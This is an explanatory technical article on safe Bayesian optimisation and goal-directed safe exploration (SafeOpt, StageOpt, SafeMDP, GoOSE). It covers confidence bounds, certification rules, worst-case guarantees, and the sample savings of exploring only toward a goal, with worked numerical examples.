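# Goal-directed exploration in safe learning: saving samples while keeping worst-case guarantees

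## What is safe learning, and what does a worst-case guarantee promise?

Safe learning is the branch of machine learning for systems that learn by trial and error but must not try anything unsafe. Such a system might choose stimulation patterns for a patient with an injured spinal cord, or settings for the controller of a running machine. Nobody knows how well an option works until somebody tries it, and a bad one can hurt the patient or wreck the machine. Most methods start from a few options that experts already trust and use each measurement to decide what else is safe to try.

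*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem the mathematical form that most later work uses. Each option x in a finite set has an unknown value f(x), and it is safe if a second unknown function, the safety constraint q, satisfies q(x) ≥ 0. The task is to find the option with the largest f(x), or in some versions to reach a goal, while trying only safe options. Trying x returns a noisy reading of f(x), q(x) or both. In the 2015 paper, the value f(x) had to be at least a threshold h, which is the special case q(x) = f(x) − h.

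Safe learning is difficult because every trial must satisfy q(x) ≥ 0, including trials run only to learn about q. Many methods for optimisation under constraints allow unsafe trials as long as the final answer is safe.

A safe learner can explore in two broad ways. In full expansion, it explores until it has certified everything it can safely reach. In goal-directed exploration, it measures only what helps to decide whether a wanted option is safe. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) built a goal-directed method around an oracle, their name for an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes which option to try next without considering safety. Skipping measurements saves money and time, but it is much less obvious whether the proofs still hold, and that depends on what they guarantee.

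### Why a seed set and some smoothness are indispensable

Without assumptions, Sui and colleagues write, this is "clearly a hopeless task". Before any measurement, q could be negative anywhere, so whatever the learner tries first could be unsafe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a statistical model does not solve this problem. The usual neutral model predicts the same middling value with the same uncertainty everywhere, so it gives no option a high probability of being safe. The learner therefore needs a seed set, a few options known to be safe before learning starts. In one film-recommendation example from the 2015 experiments, the seed set was a single film that the user had already rated 5 out of 5.

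If q can be any function, a learner that has only a seed must stay in the seed set forever. For any option it has not tried, some function fits every measurement so far but is negative at that option, and no amount of data about other options can rule this out.

What breaks the deadlock is a limit on how fast q can change. The simplest is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|q(x) − q(z)| ≤ L·d(x,z)

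for every pair of options, where d(x,z) is the distance between them. If q(z) = 1 and L = 0.5, then q cannot drop below zero anywhere within distance 2 of z. One safe option has become a safe neighbourhood.

Both requirements remain. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still start from a non-empty set of safe parameters, and the 2025 paper's definitions of bounds, width and safe set closely follow those of 2015.

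### From noisy readings to confidence bounds

Readings are noisy, so the learner never observes q(z) directly. It needs an estimate of q and a valid margin of error, and nearly all papers in this area use a Gaussian process to compute both.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function. It treats the values of q at all options as jointly normally distributed, and a function k(x,z), the kernel, sets how strongly the values at x and z go together. For a typical kernel this is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for options far apart. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, illustrate the idea with 46 temperature sensors in a building: nearby sensors show similar temperatures, so reading one is informative about the others. After t readings, collected in a list y, the model gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard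 deviation σ(x) for every option, including options nobody has tried:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the measured options, K holds the kernel values among the measured options, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the noise. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is the variance before any data minus the part the measurements explain. The variance formula does not include the readings y, so for a fixed kernel the learner can calculate how much a measurement would reduce σ before making it.

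The confidence bounds are a lower limit l(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x) and an upper limit u(x) = μ(x) + β·σ(x), for some multiplier β. The learner keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit found so far, so the bounds can only tighten. The width u(x) − l(x) measures how uncertain the learner still is at x. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, so exact knowledge would take infinitely many. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the learner stops measuring a point once the width there falls to ε.

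Everything now hangs on β. The proofs need it to be large enough that l(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ u(x) holds for all options and all times at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the failure probability δ. The choice most analyses now use comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*:

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R measures the size of the noise. B and γ need more explanation.

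B is the RKHS norm bound. Every kernel defines a family of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. It contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different points, along with the limits of such sums. The norm of a function measures how irregular it is relative to the kernel. Suppose q is +1 at one option and −1 at another. If the kernel gives the two options a correlation of 0.1, the squared norm of q is at least about 2.2. If the correlation is 0.9, so that nearly equal values are likely under the model, the squared norm is at least 20. Assuming that the norm of q is at most B therefore limits how irregular q can be.

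This assumption is related to the Lipschitz one. If the kernel defines the distance, as d(x,z) = √(k(x,x) − 2k(x,z) + k(z,z)), then B is also a Lipschitz constant, which Turchetta and colleagues use in their 2019 paper. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that ordinary engineering knowledge does not currently supply B for a real machine.

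The information capacity γ is the most information that t measurements can give about q under the model. It equals the maximum of ½·ln det(I + K/s²) over all sets of t measurements. Repeated readings of the same option give less and less new information. With k(x,x) = 1, n readings of one option yield ½·ln(1 + n/s²) units, so for a noise variance of 0.01 the first reading yields about 2.3 units and the next 99 together yield about 2.3 more. γ grows faster if the model allows q to vary quickly, because measurements of one option then give little information about distant ones. Srinivas and colleagues prove that in d dimensions γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1) for the very smooth squared exponential kernel, and no faster than a power of t for the rougher Matérn kernels.

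For example, β is about 4.7 when B = 1, R = 1, γ = 3 and δ = 0.05. Cutting the failure probability fifty-fold, to 0.001, raises β to about 5.7, and so does doubling B instead. So β grows fairly slowly as we require more confidence, but a cautious guess about the irregularity of q raises it much faster. Older formulas gave far wider limits. With the original values, the formula that Sui and colleagues took in 2015 from Srinivas and colleagues would put the limits more than 600 standard deviations from the estimate at the hundredth measurement.

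### The certification rule

Suppose the learner has already certified an option z. Its lower bound guarantees that q(z) ≥ l(z), and the Lipschitz constant guarantees that q(x) ≥ q(z) − L·d(x,z) for any other option x. Put together, x is safe whenever

l(z) − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0.

The pessimistic safe set contains the options that pass this certification rule from some certified z, with the rule applied again from the newly certified options until no more pass. The learner may try only these options, which are safe even if q is as low as the data allow. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the same principle for whole courses of action, admitting only those that satisfy the constraint under the worst model consistent with the data. Some methods drop L and certify x directly when its own lower bound l(x) is at least 0, as Bottero, Luis and colleagues do in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian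 Optimization* (2024).

A track with integer positions from 0 to 20 illustrates the rule. The true q is 1 from position 4 to position 14, falls linearly to 0 at positions 2 and 16, and is negative beyond them. It never changes by more than 0.5 between neighbouring positions, so L = 0.5. At the start, the learner knows nothing about q except L and that position 10 is safe. Four measurements at a position narrow its bounds to [q, q + 0.2]. To keep the arithmetic simple, measuring one position does not change the bounds at any other, so the learner can draw conclusions about other positions only by using the Lipschitz constant.

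The learner starts with l(10) = 0, because "safe" means only that q(10) ≥ 0, so the rule certifies only position 10. Four measurements there bring its bounds to [1, 1.2]. Position 12 now passes, since 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, but position 13 fails, since 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The same calculation applies on the left, so measuring position 10 certifies positions 8 to 12. Position 13 is in fact safe, with q = 1, but the learner has to allow for a function that fits the same data and starts falling immediately after 10.

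### What might be safe, and what is reachable

The certification rule has an optimistic counterpart, which replaces the lower bound with the upper one:

u(z) − L·d(x,z) − ε ≥ 0.

An option that passes this test could be certified if q at z turns out to be as high as the data allow. Applying the test repeatedly from the certified options gives the optimistic safe set. The test subtracts ε because the learner stops measuring z once the width is down to ε. At that point u(z) − ε is no larger than l(z), so any x that passes the optimistic test from z also passes the certification rule from z. Without the ε, some options could remain "perhaps safe" forever because no permitted measurement would settle them.

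If an option fails the optimistic test, the learner cannot certify it as safe from its current position when it knows q only to within ε. The option may still be safe but separated from the learner by a dangerous region.

An expander is a certified option whose measurement could certify further options. Formally, a certified option z is an expander if u(z) − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0 for at least one x not yet certified. Measuring a non-expander may still improve knowledge of f, but it cannot directly enlarge the safe set through the Lipschitz rule.

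Both sets depend on what the learner has measured so far, but judging a learner requires a benchmark that depends only on the problem. Sui and colleagues built one from the true q. The construction starts with the seed set and repeatedly adds every x for which some z already in the set satisfies q(z) − ε − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0, until nothing changes. The result, called the reachable safe set, contains every option that can be certified from the seed set by safe measurements alone, up to the tolerance. A learner that generalises only through the Lipschitz constant and measures q only to within ε cannot certify anything outside this set.

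| Set | Value used at z | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic safe set | lower bound l(z) | options the learner may try |
| Optimistic safe set | upper bound u(z), less ε | options that could still prove safe |
| Reachable safe set | true value q(z), less ε | yardstick in the proofs, never visible to the learner |

The reachable safe set depends on the seed and can be much smaller than the set of all safe options. If the best option lies in a separate safe region, no sequence of safe steps leads there. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on tuning mobile networks, warns that a poor seed combined with cautious settings can trap the search in its starting region. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the separate-region problem by requiring more of the seed set, though for a linear constraint the set's size need only grow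 in proportion to the number of dimensions. This suits problems where experts can vouch for many options in advance, but a doctor with a new therapy may be able to vouch for only one or two.

### Four different promises

Theorems in this field provide at least four different guarantees, though papers often treat them as one under the name "theoretical guarantees". A method can keep some of them while losing others.

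The most basic guarantee is safety at every step, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, q(x) ≥ 0 for every option x the learner ever tries. This guarantee covers the whole run, so it is far stronger than one that covers each step separately. A learner with an independent 5% risk at each step would make at least one unsafe trial in over 99% of 100-step runs. Safety over the whole run can be guaranteed because the confidence bounds hold for all options and all times simultaneously. Given these bounds, the rest of the proof in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* is short and relies on the algorithm sampling only inside the certified set.

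Safety alone is not enough, because a learner that measures the seed forever is safe but useless. Completeness rules this out by guaranteeing that the learner eventually certifies every option in the reachable safe set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, state this guarantee with two bounds. The final certified set must contain the reachable safe set for tolerance ε and lie inside the reachable safe set for tolerance 0, which a learner with perfect measurements would find. The guarantee allows options that fall between the two to be either certified or left out.

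"Eventually" could still mean after a million years, so the theorems add a finite bound on measurements. In the 2016 paper, completeness arrives no later than t*, the smallest whole number that satisfies

t* / (β²·γ) ≥ C·N / ε²

where N is the number of options in the reachable safe set for tolerance 0, C is a constant that depends on the noise, and both β and γ take their values at time t*. (The paper writes β for what is β² here.) Halving the tolerance quadruples the right-hand side, and so does quadrupling the number of reachable options. When the set of options is finite, γ grows only logarithmically in the long run, so the left-hand side eventually gets large enough and t* exists. The bound is a ceiling for the hardest case. A particular run may finish much sooner.

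The last promise, near-optimality within the reachable safe set, means that the learner ends with an option whose value of f is within a chosen margin of the best in that set. The promise doesn't cover the best safe option overall, which may be out of reach. The 2015 theorem of Sui and colleagues combines near-optimality with safety and a finite bound. All three hold jointly with probability 1 − δ because they rely on the same confidence bounds. The 2018 paper has separate theorems for safe expansion and near-optimality, each with its own margin and count of measurements.

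The distinction between completeness and near-optimality matters for goal-directed exploration because certifying a large region of safe but poor options may contribute nothing to near-optimality. Completeness requires the learner to certify every reachable option, whereas near-optimality requires only good grounds for believing that no reachable option is much better than the chosen one.

### What "worst case" covers

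A worst-case guarantee holds for every function q that the assumptions allow, even if an opponent picks the most difficult one. The norm of q must be at most B, its Lipschitz constant must be at most L, and it must be non-negative on the seed set. The noise must also be well behaved. If any of these assumptions fails, the theorem no longer applies. Whether real systems satisfy them is a separate empirical question.

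The failure probability δ remains even when every assumption is true. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) treats q as fixed, though unknown, and places the randomness in the process that generates the data. If δ = 0.05 and the learner is run many times on any single permitted q, with fresh noise each time, at least 95% of the runs will contain no unsafe trial. This differs from being safe for 95% of the possible functions, which would allow the learner to fail every time on the other 5%.

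A Bayesian guarantee averages over functions. It treats q as a random draw from the Gaussian process, so the method can regularly fail on an unlucky draw. Srinivas and colleagues prove both kinds of guarantee for the ordinary problem without safety constraints, and show that neither includes the other. On a continuous domain with the usual kernels, a random draw from the process almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm, so no finite B covers it. Assuming that q was drawn from a Gaussian process is therefore different from assuming that its norm is at most B, though a worst-case guarantee can still use a Gaussian process to calculate bounds.

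The theorems also do not distinguish between mild and severe failures. In the runs that make up δ, some reading was misleading enough to push a bound past the true value of q. The learner may then certify an unsafe option and use it to certify others, and the guarantee does not limit how many of them it tries.

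## Why did early methods learn the whole safe set?

A learner that wants the best safe option could keep trying whichever certified option looks most promising. Sui and colleagues tested this rule in 2015 as Safe-UCB, which at each step measures the certified option with the highest upper limit u(x). Safe-UCB is as safe as any other method that tries only certified options, but it can settle on a good option and never find a better one a few steps away.

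Suppose that options A, B, C and D lie in a row, one unit apart, with L = 0.5, and that an option is safe if its value is at least 0. Suppose also, for simplicity, that measuring one option does not change the bounds at the others. The learner has certified A, B and C but not D.

| Option | True value | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width | Could be the best certified option | Could help to certify D |
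|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | no | yes |

Safe-UCB measures A because A has the highest upper limit. That limit can never fall below A's true value of 1.3, so it stays above the upper limits of B and C, and Safe-UCB measures A forever. D may be the first step towards an option worth 3, but to certify D, the learner must keep measuring C until C's lower limit rises to 0.5. C is a poor option, so a learner that only exploits what it has already found does not measure it.

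Sui and colleagues saw this happen in simulation. They drew 100 random functions on a 50-by-50 grid, started from 100 different safe seeds for each function, and allowed each method 100 measurements. On average, Safe-UCB ended further from the best reachable value than their own method, SafeOpt. In some runs, Safe-UCB neglected low-value options just above the safety threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. The gap was much smaller on real data. With film ratings, SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films. With recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, the two methods sampled options of nearly the same average value. The case for expansion therefore rests mainly on the runs where exploitation fails badly, which a worst-case guarantee has to cover.

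### SafeOpt: one rule for expanding and optimising

SafeOpt gives the learner a reason to measure C. Each round has five steps:

1. Update the lower and upper limits from all the readings so far.
2. Apply the certification rule to find the current safe set.
3. Find the potential maximisers, which are the certified options whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit in the safe set.
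4. Find the expanders, the certified options that might certify something new.
5. Measure the option with the greatest width among the potential maximisers and expanders.

The highest lower limit in the table is 1.0, so A and B are potential maximisers, but C is not because its value is at most 0.9. B and C are expanders, since 1.2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 are both at least 0. A is too far from D to be an expander, since 1.4 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.1. SafeOpt measures C because it has the greatest width, even though the bounds already rule it out as the best option. Once the lower limit of C reaches 0.5, D passes the certification rule.

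SafeOpt picks the option with the widest confidence interval because one noisy reading reveals most where the learner knows least. With this rule, there is also no need to decide in advance how much effort to spend on expanding. If the expanders' intervals have become narrow and those of the potential maximisers are still wide, SafeOpt samples the maximisers, and vice versa.

The learner can stop when every width in both groups is at most ε. It then returns the certified option with the highest lower limit. The value of this option is at most ε below that of x*, the best option in the reachable safe set, which the learner has certified by then. If x* is still a potential maximiser, its width is at most ε, so its lower limit is within ε of its true value, and the returned option has a lower limit at least as high. If x* is no longer a potential maximiser, some certified option has a lower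 limit above u(x*), so the returned option is better than x*.

### StageOpt: expand first, optimise second

SafeOpt's last step compares widths directly, which works well when value and safety are the same function but is awkward when they are different quantities. In 2018, Sui and colleagues gave the example of temperature and gripping force. An uncertainty of 2 degrees can't be compared with one of 2 newtons, so the choice of units can determine what the learner measures next.

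Their solution, StageOpt, separates expanding the safe set from optimising within it. In the first stage, the learner repeatedly measures the widest expander until every expander's width is below ε. In the second, it looks for the best option inside the certified set, using almost any ordinary optimisation method. Sui and colleagues used the upper-limit rule of Safe-UCB, which can leave the learner stuck only if expansion is incomplete. If there are several safety constraints, an option must pass the certification rule for each. The split also suits clinical work, because doctors can ask a patient only about comfort in the first stage and measure the benefit of the therapy later.

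StageOpt prioritizes full expansion more than SafeOpt does. SafeOpt mixes the two kinds of measurement from the start, so it usually has a decent answer if stopped early. If StageOpt stops during its first stage, it may have mapped a large safe region without looking for the best option in it.

The split did no harm in simulation. Sui and colleagues drew random utility and safety functions on a 25-by-25 grid, with either one or three safety functions, and ran both methods for 100 iterations on 30 combinations of functions with 10 seeds each. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner. The two methods expanded the safe region similarly for the first 40 iterations. The comparison may favor StageOpt, because the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the utility, and StageOpt is designed for this kind of mismatch. The experiments also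 ended the first stage when the safe region had not grown for 10 iterations, or after 80 at the latest, a practical shortcut that the completeness theorem doesn't cover.

### The spinal-cord trial

Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient, in 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks. StageOpt chose which pattern a 32-channel electrode would use to stimulate the spinal cord. For each pattern, the researchers searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. They used a version of StageOpt that learns from preferences, so they only had to record which of two patterns worked better, though the safety readings were still numerical.

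StageOpt sampled no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region between iterations 300 and 400. After about 400 iterations, the patterns it chose clearly did better than the physicians' best choice.

This is impressive for a live trial on a person, but the trial had only one patient and no comparison group. The claim about the whole safe region is an expert judgement, because nobody knew the true region. The improvement in gripping is also hard to attribute to the algorithm. Sui and colleagues point out that their model assumes the patient's condition and response to stimulation do not improve over time. If ten weeks of training helped, later patterns would look better than earlier ones because of the training.

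At an even pace of 56 trials a week, the 300 to 400 trials of full expansion would take five to seven weeks, so the patient spent more than half of the trial period mapping what was safe.

### Full expansion on the track

We can count how many measurements the learner needs on the track from the previous section. It again starts at position 10, and with a tolerance of 0.2 it finishes with a position after four measurements. Suppose it measures only the outermost certified positions, first on the right and then on the left.

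| Position measured | Bounds afterwards | Certified positions | Measurements so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [1, 1.2] | 8 to 12 | 4 |
| 12 | [1, 1.2] | 8 to 14 | 8 |
| 14 | [1, 1.2] | 8 to 16 | 12 |
| 16 | [0, 0.2] | 8 to 16 | 16 |
| 8 | [1, 1.2] | 6 to 16 | 20 |
| 6 | [1, 1.2] | 4 to 16 | 24 |
| 4 | [1, 1.2] | 2 to 16 | 28 |
| 2 | [0, 0.2] | 2 to 16 | 32 |

The run takes 32 measurements and certifies all 15 safe positions. Measuring position 16 adds nothing to the safe set, but the learner can determine this only after taking the four measurements there. They put the upper limit on q(16) at 0.2, so position 16 cannot certify 17, because 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The positions further in cannot certify it either. For example, position 14 could certify 17 only if q(14) were at least 1.5, but then q(16) would have to be at least 0.5, which is above its upper limit.

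Measuring only the outermost positions is a form of full expansion that takes fewer measurements than the published rule. On this track, a measurement does not change the bounds at other positions, so every unmeasured position still has an infinite upper bound and counts as an expander. Applied strictly, the published rule would measure all 15 certified positions and take 60 measurements. With a real Gaussian process, measurements at one position also narrow the bounds at its neighbours, which avoids many of the extra measurements.

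### Why expansion always finishes

Sui and colleagues prove that the first part of StageOpt ends, and that by then it has certified everything reachable. The proof divides the expansion into shorter stages, with a new stage beginning each time the learner certifies something new.

While the set stands still, upper limits can only fall, so an option can stop being an expander but cannot become one. Widths can only fall too. Since the learner always measures the widest expander, the width at each new measurement is no greater than the width at any earlier one in the same stage. The information capacity γ limits how large these widths can be in total, because their squares add up to at most C₁·β²·γ, where C₁ = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²) and s² is the noise variance. After n measurements in the stage, the latest width is the smallest of the n, so its square is at most the average:

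width ≤ √(C₁·β²·γ / n)

For the usual kernels, β²·γ grows slowly enough that this limit eventually falls below ε, after which every expander has a width of at most ε.

Now suppose that some option in the reachable safe set is still uncertified. The reachable safe set grows outwards from the seed, one application of the rule at a time, so at some point it must cross the edge of the certified set. This means that there is a certified option z and an uncertified option x with

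q(z) − ε − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0.

The upper limit at z is at least q(z), so z is an expander and its width is at most ε. The lower limit at z is therefore at least q(z) − ε. Putting this into the inequality gives l(z) − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0, which satisfies the certification rule, so x becomes certified. Once the widths are at most ε, either the safe set grows or the learner has already certified everything reachable.

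The safe set can grow only a limited number of times. Each enlargement adds at least one option, and the learner never certifies anything outside R̄₀(S₀), the reachable safe set for seed S₀ and tolerance 0. The theorem for StageOpt guarantees complete expansion within t* measurements. The condition on t* has the same form as the one from 2016 in the previous section, with |R̄₀(S₀)| for the number of options in that set:

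t* / (β²·γ) ≥ C₁·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε².

With several safety constraints, γ has to include the readings for all of them. The extra 1 isn't needed, because the seed set contains at least one option. That leaves at most |R̄₀(S₀)| − 1 stages that enlarge the set and one last stage that doesn't, for a total of at most |R̄₀(S₀)|. The appendix of the 2018 paper uses |R̄₀(S₀)| without the extra 1.

The factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 is the price of full expansion in the worst case. The theorem for StageOpt's second part, which finds an option within a margin ζ of the best, has no such factor. Its condition on the number of measurements Y simplifies to

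Y / (β²·γ) ≥ 32 / ζ².

For a noise variance of 0.01, C₁ is about 1.7. With 1,000 reachable options and ε = ζ, the right-hand side for expansion is about 54 times as large as the one for optimisation, before allowing for the growth of β and γ. So nearly all of the samples in the worst-case bound are for mapping the safe set.

On the track, the bound is far above the number of measurements actually used. With 15 reachable positions, a tolerance of 0.2 and the same noise variance, the right-hand side for expansion is about 693. Even if β²·γ were only 10, the bound would be nearly 7,000 measurements, compared with 32 in the run above. One reason is that the proof covers the case where each enlargement adds only one option, while the run certified 14 new positions in six enlargements.

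The proof also depends on how the learner certifies options. In 2015 Sui and colleagues considered a learner that can certify an option using either the Lipschitz constant L or the option's own lower limit. They could still prove a version of their theorem, but with the total number of options, safe or not, in place of |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1. Using the lower limits alone is popular because it doesn't require knowing L, but *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* notes that this gives up the guarantee of exploration.

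### When the learner has to travel

So far the learner could jump to any certified option, but a robot has to travel there and be able to leave again. Turchetta and colleagues extended full expansion to this problem in 2016 with a method called SafeMDP. They model the world as a finite Markov decision process, which here means a finite set of states, a set of actions in each state, and a known rule for where each action leads. The learner does not know which states or actions are safe.

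A crater shows why certification is no longer enough. A rover may be able to drive down into it without any dangerous move and then find that every way out is too steep. SafeMDP therefore lets the learner enter a state only if the state meets three conditions:

- It passes the certification rule.
- A single action leads to it from a state that the learner could already visit.
- A path through certified states leads from it back to the states that the learner could already visit.

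Among the states that meet all three, SafeMDP picks the widest expander, follows the shortest safe path to it and takes a reading. The learner must also be able to get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed. A single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough. With these additions, Turchetta and colleagues prove safety along the whole path, and completeness for everything that the learner can both reach and leave safely.

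They tested SafeMDP on a model of real Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill and a crater. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the safety limit was a cautious 25°. In 525 iterations SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The alternatives did much worse:

- A learner that ignored the return condition quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
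- A learner that considered return paths but not the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move.
- A learner that met all the safety conditions but measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not it could expand the set, stayed safe and covered only a small part of the area.

The last result supports the early methods. They learn the whole safe set, but restricting measurements to expanders already saves many samples. The experiment is a weaker test of the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier of the standard deviation at a constant much smaller than the theoretical value, and chose it to make each step safe rather than the whole run. SafeMDP can also waste travel, because the expander with the widest confidence interval may be at the other end of the safe region.

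### The same rules today

Engineers still use SafeOpt and its descendants. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes SafeOpt's 2015 approach as the most popular way to identify the safe set. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* lists applications to medical devices, quadrotors, a robot arm and a rotating pendulum. Its algorithm handles more kinds of noise but keeps SafeOpt's rule of measuring the option with the widest confidence interval among the potential maximisers and expanders. In a simulation with a Franka robot arm, the algorithm tuned two controller settings over 200 iterations without a safety violation. Its bound on running time still includes the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1, but the paper does not prove that the bound is finite for every kind of noise.

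*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses a version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints to tune the tilt and beam width of mobile-network antennas. Testing one setting in a live network can take a day. The paper's main idea is to start with data from a similar antenna. In simulation, the learner then found the best tilt about seven iterations sooner, which would save a week in practice.

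If each measurement takes a day, full expansion on the 21-position track would take a month, and much of that time may go to options nobody wants. Turchetta and colleagues returned to the problem in 2019 and showed a case where StageOpt kept taking measurements near the safety limit even though the learner had already certified the best option.

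## How does goal-directed safe exploration work, and how much does it save?

StageOpt kept measuring in that case because its first stage ends only when it has settled every expander, even those that lead nowhere useful. To avoid this, Turchetta and colleagues proposed Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration (GoOSE), which works with a second algorithm called the oracle. The oracle proposes options that look worth trying, and GoOSE checks whether each one is safe, exploring only when it can't yet tell.

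Almost any existing learning algorithm can serve as the oracle without modification, because GoOSE controls which options it may choose from. In the 2019 experiments on optimisation, the oracle was the same upper-limit rule that Sui and colleagues used in the second stage of StageOpt. A rover with a fixed destination doesn't need an oracle.

### The main loop

GoOSE keeps two sets up to date. The learner may try anything in the pessimistic safe set, and the oracle may propose anything in the optimistic safe set. At the start, the pessimistic set is just the seed set and the optimistic set contains every option. Each round then runs as follows:

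1. The oracle proposes an option x* from the optimistic safe set.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic safe set, the learner tries it and passes the reading of f to the oracle, which makes a new proposal.
3. If not, the learner measures q at some certified option and recalculates both sets.
4. If x* is no longer in the optimistic safe set, the learner drops it and asks for another proposal. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

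The oracle's early proposals may well be unsafe, but this does no harm because the learner never tries an uncertified option. A rejected proposal still uses up measurements of q without yielding a measurement of f.

The saving comes from step 3, where the learner has to pick a certified option to measure:

1. List the certified options whose width is still above ε.
2. List the targets, which are the options in the optimistic safe set that don't yet pass the certification rule. Give each target a priority, a number that is higher if the target matters more for settling x*.
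3. Go down the targets from the highest priority until some listed option x could certify a target z, meaning that u(x) − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0.
4. Among all the listed options that could certify a target of that priority, measure the one with the greatest width.

The proposal x* is usually too far away for any certified option to certify it in one step. The learner therefore goes down the ranking to the most relevant target that it might be able to certify now. The inequality is the earlier test for an expander, restricted to targets of a single priority. GoOSE starts from an option outside the safe set and works back to the measurement that would help most, whereas SafeOpt and StageOpt start from uncertain options inside the set.

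The learner always has a useful measurement to make while x* is undecided. If every certified option that could help had a width of at most ε, the ε in the optimistic test would ensure that x* had already been certified or had left the optimistic safe set.

GoOSE can also certify more options after each measurement than SafeMDP, the undirected method from 2016. SafeMDP applies the certification rule once after each measurement, whereas GoOSE repeats it until nothing changes. Suppose m options form a chain in which the lower limit of each is already high enough to certify the next. GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one iteration, while SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations.

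### Getting there and back

GoOSE treats the options as a network, with a link from x to y if the learner can try y immediately after x. When an engineer tunes a machine, any setting can follow any other, so every pair of settings is linked. For a rover, the links join neighbouring places.

When some options in the network aren't directly linked, GoOSE keeps SafeMDP's requirement that the learner can reach each option safely and return safely. After applying the certification rule, GoOSE removes any option that lacks a safe way in or a safe way back. It repeats both steps on the remaining options until the set stops changing.

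The optimistic safe set must also meet these conditions, with upper limits in place of lower ones. Once the measurements rule out every way of climbing out of a crater, the crater's floor leaves the optimistic safe set and the oracle can no longer propose it, so the learner doesn't take any measurements to find out how level the floor is.

### The priority function

GoOSE accepts any priority function, and its worst-case theorem, the subject of the next section, holds for all of them. In practice the choice makes a large difference. Turchetta and colleagues recommend a priority based on path cost:

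h(x) = −(cost of the cheapest path from x to x* inside the optimistic safe set)

A target next to x* has a priority near zero, targets further away have lower priorities, and targets with no path to x* come last. The paths run through places that might be safe, so they change as the learner gathers data. If the learner finds that a ridge is too steep, the shortest remaining path goes round it, and the learner switches to targets along that route.

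The designer still has to choose a weight for each link, with lower weights preferred. Links could get low weights when they join options that are close together by the kernel's measure of distance, so that measuring each option on the path makes it easy to certify the next. They could instead get low weights where measuring an option would reveal a lot about x*.

If every target has the same priority, the search stops at the first level, and the learner measures the option with the widest confidence interval among those that could certify at least one target. This is SafeMDP's selection rule, so undirected exploration is GoOSE with an uninformative priority.

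### The track with a goal

Suppose the oracle proposes position 15 on the 21-position track, and targets closer to 15 have higher priority. The learner starts at position 10 and again stops measuring a position after four measurements. In this run it also uses L to compute upper bounds on q at unmeasured positions. For example, if q(10) is at most 1.2, then q(12) is at most 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2.

| Certified positions | Positions that could certify 15 | Position measured | Measurements so far |
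|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 to 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 to 14 | 13 and 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 8 to 16 | 15 is now certified | none | 12 |

In the second row, position 12 could certify position 15, because that requires q(12) to be at least 1.5 and its upper limit is 2.2. Position 11 could not, because it would need a value of at least 2 and its upper limit is 1.7. In the third row, positions 13 and 14 could both certify 15. The learner measures 14 because its width is larger, at 2.2 compared with 1.2 for position 13. The measurement raises the lower limit at 14 to 1. Position 15 then passes the certification rule, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

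The learner can try position 15 after 12 measurements, none of them to the left of position 10. Full expansion took 32 measurements. It would still take 32 if it made the same extra use of L, because the published rule would then measure exactly the eight outermost positions from the earlier run.

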